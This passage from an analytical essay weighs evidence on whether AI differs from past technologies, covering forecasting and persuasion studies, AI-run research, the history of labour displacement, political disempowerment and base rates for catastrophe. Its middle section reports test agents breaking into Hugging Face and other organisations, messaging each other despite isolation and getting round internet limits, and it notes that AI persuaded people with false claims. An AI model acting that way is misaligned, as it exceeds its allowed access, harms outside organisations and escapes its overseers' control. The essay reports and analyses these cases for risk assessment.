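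As worded, the prediction still stands, because none of these results shows AI clearly beating a team of trained people at geopolitics. But it looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025. The gap shrank from 20 points to about one in less than a year, and although AI may level off at the human level, the scores don't show that it will.

Forecasting may now be where chess was in the early 2000s. Telling the Future reports that top forecasters already use AI for research and that AI can do a week of their work in half an hour. It also raises the question of how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the cofounder of FutureSearch, a forecasting company, said the job of a superforecaster it employs was not secure in the medium term. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*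 argues for using superforecasters and AI together. None of these forecasting contests compared the same AI system with and without a person, the comparison that settled whether human help still improved the machine's play in chess.

People probably still forecast better than AI on some questions that matter to governments, such as what will happen if a minister raises a tax. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI did significantly worse on these conditional questions when researchers tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on them, but expected it to improve gradually.

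### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. This matters for control as well as fraud, because the people who check an AI system often have to rely on information from the system itself.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

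| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a public tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The middle column shows results relative to people who chatted about something non-political. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap, but not by enough to rule out chance.

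AI lost its advantage in persuasion when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the speed and length of human debaters' replies. It normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The researchers think AI was more persuasive without the limits because it made more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

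Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this result in their support, since the AI did no better than a good debater when given the same time and space. But they also argued that human slowness seldom matters outside fields like chess. Here, the debaters lost to the AI at full speed and drew with it only when it was slowed down, which nobody would do in a real campaign.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

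This doesn't satisfy the prediction as worded. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly. A pound is a small amount, and someone who cares about children may not regard giving it away as a loss. The attitude experiments don't satisfy the prediction either, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy.

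The prediction therefore remains untested. But the reason behind it, that trained people are near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, now looks wrong for text conversations. No individual debater or layperson had a higher estimated effect than AI. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, ten months later for most of them, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

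It is hard to test ethically whether AI is better than a trained salesperson at persuading people to act against their own interests, because a realistic test would put volunteers' savings at risk. Researchers could instead give people money in a game, make one choice plainly worse for them, and compare how many people each persuades to take it.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

People can lose control of an AI system without being persuaded of anything. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's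 scoring worked.

Anthropic disclosed that month that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests its staff had misconfigured. The break-ins went back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. The same month, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got round a limit on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training and most other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which the company's agents had probed US government websites.

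On one reading, these were ordinary engineering failures. A test that can reach another company's computers breaks Narayanan and Kapoor's rule about limiting access, and Anthropic has said its tests were misconfigured. People then found the problems, published them and stopped some of the work, much as an airline grounds its planes after a crash.

But the monitoring was slow. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. If a leading laboratory can take a week to notice, a hospital or a bank might take longer.

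On the other reading, the agents did something that no earlier tool could do. Software had escaped before. In 1988 a program written by the student Robert Morris spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers, far more than he had intended, but it followed steps he had written. Nobody at OpenAI had written the steps for attacking Hugging Face, and the agents shared information and worked together to carry out the attack.

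Both readings can be true. The controls failed, and the failure did more harm because the agents could find and use the gaps. That ability makes safety harder, whether or not an agent really wants anything. The incidents show that AI agents can act outside people's control for days, but not that people are unable to prevent it, because the tests lacked some of the basic protections that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

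### AI systems that do AI research

Recursive self-improvement would make AI harder to control. Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, describes AI as a tool that may become independent. Anthropic has said that securing and monitoring AI systems would matter much more if they could build their own successors.

The laboratories' own figures show rapid change. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI said that month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People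 still had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go only about 35 per cent faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. After rising from 1 to 26 per cent in seven months, AI's share could reach half fairly soon, but the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over.

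There is little independent evidence. In the two case studies that Narayanan and Kapoor publicised in August 2026, agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This fits Narayanan's view that research depends on judgement that is hard to specify. But two papers are a very small sample, and the main agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer Anthropic's best model.

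### Results that would move each side

Narayanan and Kapoor would have good reason to change their minds if AI clearly beat a team of superforecasters who had discussed the questions, updated their forecasts and used simple tools. They would have even more reason if adding those people to the AI made its forecasts less accurate. This has already happened in chess, but they chose forecasting because they expected people to keep up with AI there.

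The result most damaging to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control would be another break-in by an AI system during a test, if outside inspectors had approved the test beforehand and the system had only the access its task needed. They could then no longer blame careless engineering. The most damaging result for their argument about research would be a laboratory whose pace doubled and stayed doubled while people set only the broad aims. Narayanan already says that his framework holds only until a sharp change of roughly that kind.

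Exceptionalists should worry less if people working with AI still outperform AI alone after several more generations of models. They should also worry less if laboratories tighten their controls and the break-ins stop even as the agents become more capable. A year without break-ins would prove little if the agents were weaker or more restricted.

Good's argument implies that machines able to do the research should speed it up. People who accept it would have the most trouble explaining why progress went no faster if AI had led nearly all of a laboratory's research for several years. Something other than a shortage of researchers would have to be holding it back.

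## Whether people keep their place when machines do the work

Researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, and most people work in more ordinary jobs. People have feared losing those jobs to machines since the first textile mills, but in the long run their fears have proved wrong. Kishtainy (2025) points out in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that if each wave of machinery over the past two centuries had added to unemployment, hardly anyone would still be working.

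The history of telephone operators shows how people stayed employed. The telephone created their job, and later technology almost abolished it. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) reports that handling a million long-distance calls took several thousand American operators in the late 1940s, several hundred a decade later, and a few dozen by 1979. By then other people were working as programmers. People also took part of the gain from technology as free time, and the average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s.

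### Displacement and reinstatement

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains this record by treating production as a list of tasks. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose the income from it (the displacement effect). When someone creates a new task that people do better than machines, workers gain income (the reinstatement effect). Machines also make the whole economy more productive, which raises spending on the tasks people still do.

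Suppose an economy earns £1,000 a day and spends it equally on ten tasks. People do eight of them and machines do two, so wages come to £800. Machines then take over two more tasks, which leaves people with 60 per cent of the income. If this raises total income to £1,200, wages fall to £720, but if total income rises to £1,500, wages rise to £900. Workers therefore lose most from machines that are only slightly cheaper than they are, because those machines take their tasks and add little income.

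Now suppose total income is £1,200 and two new tasks appear that only people can do well. People then do eight of the twelve tasks and earn two thirds of the income, which is again £800.

This model does not guarantee that the new tasks will appear or that people will do them. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment in recent decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth.

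### British wages in the industrial revolution

New work can arrive too late for the people who lost the old work. Allen (2009) estimates in *Engels' pause* that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

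Allen thinks the new inventions made machinery and buildings more valuable, so profits rose. The owners saved and invested part of their profits, and by the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital for wages to rise along with output. If he is right, the pause in wage growth, which lasted longer than most working lives, was part of how industry grew.

Other economic historians dispute both figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculates the rise in output by Allen's own method and gets 39 per cent. The estimates of wages differ much more:

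| Source of the estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein, the figure Allen quotes | 12% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show no pause. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Clark's series, or Humphries and Weisdorf's, but he still rejects the idea that capitalists took the gains at workers' expense. Calculating labour's share of national income requires comparing wages with the prices of what Britain produced, but Allen had to use the prices of what workers bought. The difference matters because cotton cloth and other exports were getting much cheaper. Crafts finds that labour's share rose from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen's figures show it falling to 44 per cent.

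Crafts also notes that the population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770. He estimates that in earlier centuries such growth would have cut wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise in wages was a good result. His argument makes the industrial revolution a weak precedent for the fear that AI will shift income from workers to owners. Such a shift is still possible, because he also finds that productivity grew slowly during the industrial revolution, and AI might raise it much faster.

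Averages also hide what happened to particular trades. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) describes how machines first enriched handloom weavers and then ruined them. Factory spinning made yarn cheap in the 1780s, and manufacturers needed many more weavers to turn it into cloth. The number of handloom weavers in Britain peaked at close to a quarter of a million around 1810 to 1820. For about twenty years from the late 1790s, they earned more than building labourers.

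Those high wages made even a bad machine worth developing to replace the weavers. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803, and it wove at about half the speed of a good handloom weaver. Factory owners could still profit from it because they ran it 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women, who earned less. A separate machine for preparing the yarn let one weaver and an assistant run two looms. By 1860 the power loom was three times as fast as the hand weaver. Handloom weavers' wages had collapsed in the 1820s, and their jobs disappeared soon afterwards.

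An economist studying weavers in 1805 would have found that mechanisation was very good for them. It is risky to infer from a worker's gains today that a technology will keep complementing that worker, because higher wages may make it profitable to build a machine that does the job instead.

### Leontief's horses

Weavers' children could at least find other work. The economist Wassily Leontief worried that people might one day be unable to, like farm horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would become less important to production, as horses did until tractors replaced them.

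He thought the past was a poor guide because computers differed from earlier machines. Conversable Economist (2016), a blog, quotes him arguing in 1982 that earlier machines had replaced human muscle, while computers were taking over the work of the nervous system. Exceptionalists make essentially the same argument about substitution forty years later. American unemployment was above 10 per cent in 1982 and has generally been far lower since, so his warning has been wrong so far.

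New tasks kept horses in work for a long time, so their history is less simple than the comparison suggests. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, describes how railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one by 1833. But the railways brought far more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

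Then the internal combustion engine took over both the old tasks and the new ones. The United States had more than 20 million horses in the 1910s. Their number had fallen 70 per cent from its peak by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960. The decline was gradual. In 1915 a tractor company assured farmers in a booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

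Some economists argue that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least far behind the machines. They are right, but horses also had a comparative advantage when tractors replaced them. The essay gives the example of a horse that can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is ten times better at hauling but only five times better at ploughing, so the horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

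Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed, with the price of hay halving between 1910 and 1930, but horses still cost too much to keep. AI might cut the cost of living by more than tractors cut the cost of keeping a horse, and a person could then live on a very low wage. AI would help less if machines competed with people for land and energy.

### What horses lacked

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own shares in the companies that make the machines, vote to tax the machines, and insist on being served by other people. They can also learn new trades, but that would no longer protect them if machines could do every task.

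Some demand for human service would survive. Most of the jobs left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, require a horse, and some jobs require a person. People pay far more to hear a singer live than on a recording, and many would want a human priest or judge even if a machine gave better advice or rulings. Nobody knows how many people such work could support. Such work would also depend on customers having money, and they couldn't all earn it by selling services to each other if somebody else owned the machines that grew their food.

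In principle, people could still live on the profits of machines they owned. But most people own very little, so this would protect the majority only if governments redistributed shares or income. Leontief wrote that "human beings are not horses; they can reason," and that in a democracy they can vote. He wanted them to vote for shorter working hours and for policies that kept family incomes rising. Both property and votes depend on governments to uphold them, so the next question is why governments do.

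### Whether states serve people because they need them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have served people partly because they couldn't do without them. A government needs workers to pay its taxes, officials to run its offices and soldiers to defend it. If it treats these people too badly, they can strike, refuse orders or rebel. The paper argues that this dependence may do even more than elections to keep governments in line, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

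AI could gradually remove governments' dependence on their citizens. Firms that replaced workers would outcompete firms that didn't, and governments would draw more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. Automated police and armies would have no human members who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Citizens might still vote, but a government that ignored the result would risk much less. Unemployed citizens who received government payments would depend on the government more than it depended on them. All this could happen without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone. Farrell raised a similar worry when comparing AI with markets and bureaucracies.

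*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The other half of the argument is that being needed gives people political standing, and a historical test of this claim produces mixed results.

The history of mass armies fits fairly well with the idea that people gain political rights when the state needs them. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30 in 1918, after conscripting millions of men, many of whom could not vote. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting teenagers to fight in Vietnam. But Prussia had conscription from 1814, and until 1918 its state elections gave far more weight to the votes of men who paid more tax. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

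Historians also have rival explanations for why the vote was extended. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites extended it to prevent revolutions. That supports Kulveit and colleagues, since automated police would make a revolution harder. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the British elite wanted reform even without fear of the people, because politicians with more voters to please would spend less on favours and more on things like sanitation.

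A government that depends on its people can also control them rather than serve them. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that governments in Europe and Latin America, frightened by internal conflict, often expanded primary schooling to teach children obedience. Kulveit and colleagues cite Paglayan to support a different view, that states invested in schools because they needed capable citizens.

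States that live on oil revenue are the closest existing parallel to a state living on the profits of AI. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported in 2011 that countries followed over long periods did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil had hindered democracy only since the 1970s, when governments took over revenue that had previously gone to foreign companies. That answer is plausible and fits the theory, because a government can stop depending on taxpayers only if it receives the oil money itself. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

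Qatar fits the theory poorly. Its citizens pay no income tax and do little of the physical work, yet the state gives them generous benefits, though little power. Migrants, who make up most of the population and do most of the work, have few rights. Slave societies depended on their slaves at least as much as Qatar depends on migrants. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and cost the state a great deal, but politicians court them because they vote.

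So being needed has not been enough to give people standing, and it has not always been necessary. It helps when people can threaten to withhold what others need from them, as a striking miner can and a slave usually can't. None of these cases shows what would happen to people who could withhold nothing, because even the richest oil state has needed human guards, who, unlike obedient machines, can refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed.

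The cases suggest that timing matters. Norwegians already had strong institutions when the oil money came, and they put much of it into a public fund. People who want a claim on AI's profits would have a better chance of getting one while employers and governments still need them.

### Employment since ChatGPT

Employers do still need them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examine payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, and find no widespread loss of jobs to AI. They do find a large gap among the youngest workers, depending on how much of an occupation's work AI could do:

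| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| Workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, other three fifths | +10% |

For every 100 young workers each group started with, there are now 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others, a gap of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay has not changed in the same way. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is level or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

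AI may not be the cause of the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the study first appeared in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms. But they also found that the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, that part of it predates ChatGPT, and that it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect.

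Other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, according to a brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Studies of the workforce as a whole have mostly found little effect. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab reported in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had after the arrival of earlier technologies such as the internet.

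The Danish survey by Humlum and Vestergaard is the strongest evidence so far of no effect, because they matched workers' answers to official records of pay and hours. About two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect of more than about 2 per cent on either pay or hours. They also found early signs of reinstatement, with around 8 per cent of workers having new tasks because of chatbots, including teachers who now had to check whether pupils had written their own homework. The Danish and American results are compatible, since a small group of young applicants could do badly without changing the average for everyone who has a job. The Danish records stop before AI agents became common.

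### Telling a transition from a replacement

Handloom weavers lost nearly everything in a transition that left later generations much richer, so a widening gap for young workers would not by itself show that AI was replacing people. English transport employed more horses than ever shortly before the motor lorry arrived, so steady total employment would not show that people were safe either.

The speed of the change doesn't distinguish the two outcomes either. Tractors replaced farm horses over about forty years, so machines could also replace people gradually, and Narayanan may well be right that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

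The best evidence of whether AI is replacing people or this is a normal transition would be who does the new work. In a normal transition, young people shut out of one occupation would find jobs in others within a few years, at similar pay, and people would keep most new tasks long enough to build careers on them. In a replacement, AI would take over new tasks almost as soon as they appeared. For example, if schools soon had another AI system check homework, the Danish teachers' new task would have lasted only a few years. One such case would mean little, but it would be alarming if AI took over most new tasks this quickly.

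Wages would provide a second test. British wages eventually caught up with output after a long pause, so a normal transition could include another one. Replacement would become the better explanation if the gap spread from young workers to experienced ones and into occupations that had seemed safe, and if employers still didn't want people at lower wages. Rapid growth in output would strengthen that conclusion by ruling out a recession as the cause of the lost jobs.

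The political danger should be measured separately. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make. Governments already know how much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages. If that share fell steadily while automated systems took over policing and defence, citizens would be losing the means of pressure that even people without a vote have sometimes had.

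## What past dangers say about the risk from AI

Beyond the loss of jobs or political influence to machines, some people fear that AI could destroy humanity. The usual reply is that people have feared many new technologies and none of them destroyed humanity, so AI probably won't either. This argument relies on a base rate, so how reassuring it is depends on which past cases one counts.

### Laplace's rule

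In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of an event from nothing but a record of trials. If the event has happened s times in n trials, his rule of succession puts its chance on the next trial at:

chance = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before the first trial, every probability of the event from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. A perfect safety record therefore never lowers the estimated probability to zero, though a long one brings it close.

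| Reference class | Past cases | Ended in extinction | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major inventions | About 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical, biological) | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Revolutions on the scale of farming (farming, industry) | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Arrival of a more capable species (for Neanderthals and Denisovans) | 2 | 2 | 75% |

The number of inventions is a guess, but even a count of 10,000 would only lower the chance from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. The last row is written from the point of view of the species that was there first. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom writes that the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to both extinctions.

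The figures for the three small classes come mostly from the imaginary trials. With no past cases, the rule gives 50 per cent, and two or three safe ones can't bring that down very far. Some statisticians would count each imaginary trial as half a trial, which lowers the chance for weapons from 20 per cent to 12.5 and the chance for revolutions from 25 to 17.

The species row also depends on what counts as a disaster. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orang-utans survived the arrival of humans, and including them gives two extinctions in five cases and a 43 per cent chance of extinction. But all five species lost control of their future, and if that is the disaster people fear, the chance is 86 per cent.

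Laplace's rule can be used to estimate the risk from AI only after someone has decided which past cases AI resembles. The claim that history shows AI to be safe assumes that AI is one more invention, while the estimate of 75 per cent assumes that it is more like a new species.

### What survivors can observe

The record may also make the past look safer than it was. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so people who count past inventions will always find that humanity survived them. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow".

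Imagine 200 inhabited planets. On half of them inventions are harmless, and on the other half each major invention has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. After ten major inventions, about 35 of the 100 dangerous planets still have people on them. People on all of the roughly 135 planets that are still inhabited see the same record of ten major inventions and no extinction.

Philosophers disagree about what those people should conclude. Some think they learn nothing, because they were bound to see a perfect record on either kind of planet. Others think the record is somewhat reassuring, because most people who see one live on safe planets. On this view, each of them should put the chance of living on a dangerous planet at 35 in 135, or 26 per cent, rather than 50.

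The effect hides only disasters that leave no witnesses. Bostrom counts civilisation as "devastated" if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if world output halves for more than a decade. As a share of the population, that many deaths would be more than double the toll of both world wars and the 1918 flu combined, but most people would survive to record it. No invention has caused a disaster on that scale, which is real evidence of safety. It is better evidence about bombs and germs, which can kill some people without killing everyone, than about an AI system that behaved well until it was sure of winning.

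The record of a disaster depends on who survives to write it. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that history contains no true singularities, only rapid changes that societies eventually learned to govern. For example, he says states and markets absorbed the exchange of crops, animals, people and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions behind those voyages could count as a civilisation-destroying event for the indigenous peoples of the Americas. Disease killed most of the victims, so the destruction can't be attributed to technology alone. Still, humanity can survive an event that destroys the societies of a large part of its population.

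### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nobody can put a ball back. People haven't drawn a black ball so far, but Bostrom says they "have just been lucky" and doesn't credit their caution.

Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that might have been easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where a bomb needs only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. There, Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop their research without telling them why, and telling them would have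 spread the secret. Before long any good physics student could have worked out how to make a bomb, and a few people would have used one.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that devastation becomes extremely likely once technology reaches a certain level, unless the world has first left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, and no world institution can reliably stop states from endangering each other. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

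A long safe record is only weak evidence against him. By an extension of Laplace's rule, after n safe inventions the chance of at least one disaster in the next m is m / (n + m + 1). After 1,000 safe inventions, the next one is almost certainly safe, but the chance of at least one disaster in the next 1,000 is about 50 per cent.

That calculation covers all future inventions and gives no reason to think that AI is the black ball. Bostrom's argument matters more for AI because inventions don't come in random order. Almost nothing invented before 1945 could have destroyed civilisation, whatever people did with it, so the thousand safe inventions are little evidence that a much more powerful one will be safe. Companies have also released many AI models without a catastrophe, but most were too weak to cause one, so their record is little evidence that future models will be safe.

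This leaves very few relevant cases, which is a reason to be unsure rather than to expect disaster. The difference matters because Bostrom thinks full protection from dangerous technologies in general would take constant worldwide surveillance and far stronger global government, and he accepts that this could lead to totalitarianism.

### Past alarms

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) uses Preston as an example of an old pattern, and finds similar fears about writing in ancient Greece, novels in the eighteenth century, and later television and social media.

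She describes a four-stage cycle. People start to worry about a new technology, usually once children spend a lot of time on it. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists begin almost from scratch because they treat each technology as unlike the one before. Their work is too slow to guide policy, and then a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that.

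The fear that chatbots make children lazy or lonely fits this pattern closely, so Orben gives good reason to be wary of that fear. She gives much less reason to dismiss the fear of catastrophe. Preston thought that radio dramas made children nervous and disturbed their sleep, not that they threatened human survival. If she exaggerated, that is little reason to doubt a different kind of fear, which other people hold for other reasons.

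Some of the earlier fears may have been true. According to Orben, people often move on to the next technology before research has settled whether the fears about the last one were true.

Lists of false alarms can include warnings that helped prevent the harm they predicted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Governments later phased the gases out under the Montreal Protocol, and the worst damage never came. Someone who counted only disasters might record the warning as a false alarm.

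Fears about physics experiments are a closer precedent for AI. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A report commissioned by Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the bomb, concluded that this was unreasonable to expect, but recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. The physicists were right, but such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react.

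The physicists understood the reaction they were worried about well enough to calculate whether it could happen, which gave them a better reason for confidence than the safety of earlier explosives. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI.

### Learning from accidents

A dangerous technology can become safe if people survive its failures and learn from them. By the late 1840s, boiler explosions on American steamboats had killed more than 2,500 people. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, under which inspectors tested boilers and licensed engineers. Explosions became less common, but the *Sultana* still blew up in 1865 and killed more than 1,100 people.

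Aviation improved far more. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, engineers repeatedly pressurized a fuselage in a water tank until it split, and traced the failure to metal fatigue. In 1956 a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people, and Congress responded by creating the Federal Aviation Agency. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimate that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

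Food safety shows that people can know how to prevent an accident and still not act until one happens. In the 1960s the food company Pillsbury developed a method for finding and controlling each point where contamination could enter food. It did this for NASA, which could not risk food poisoning in a spacecraft. The US government did not require meat plants to use the method until 1996, three years after contaminated hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain killed four children and made more than 700 people ill.

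Boiler explosions, aircraft crashes and illness from hamburgers were frequent and visible, and each was small enough for society to carry on. Governments couldn't learn to manage nuclear weapons from a series of nuclear wars, but they did have near misses. In 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system and appeared to show a Soviet attack. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Bostrom adds that the plotters in the Moscow coup of August 1991 at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

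Experts disagree about how near these misses were. President Kennedy thought the chance of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 leading to nuclear war was between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate, based on a set of near misses, that nuclear war between the two superpowers was more likely than not. But the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the risk was always very low. Petrov's case can support either view, because a machine raised a false alarm and a person caught it.

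Near misses leave witnesses, so the survivor effect can't remove them all from the historical record, and governments can learn from them. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications line the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

AI failures so far have been more like steamboat accidents. After the agent break-ins of 2026, the companies were able to publish what went wrong and tighten their controls. An AI system that escaped permanently or helped someone start a pandemic would be more like a nuclear war, because the first failure could be the worst. Getting better at preventing small failures is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone could prevent a large one.

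### Four precedents for governing AI

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, compares four technologies that governments have had to deal with since 1945. Vermeer's table does not rate AI, so the last column here is a judgement based partly on his discussion.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Advanced AI |
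|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Both military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less and less | No | No | Yes, for the best models |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not copies of a model |

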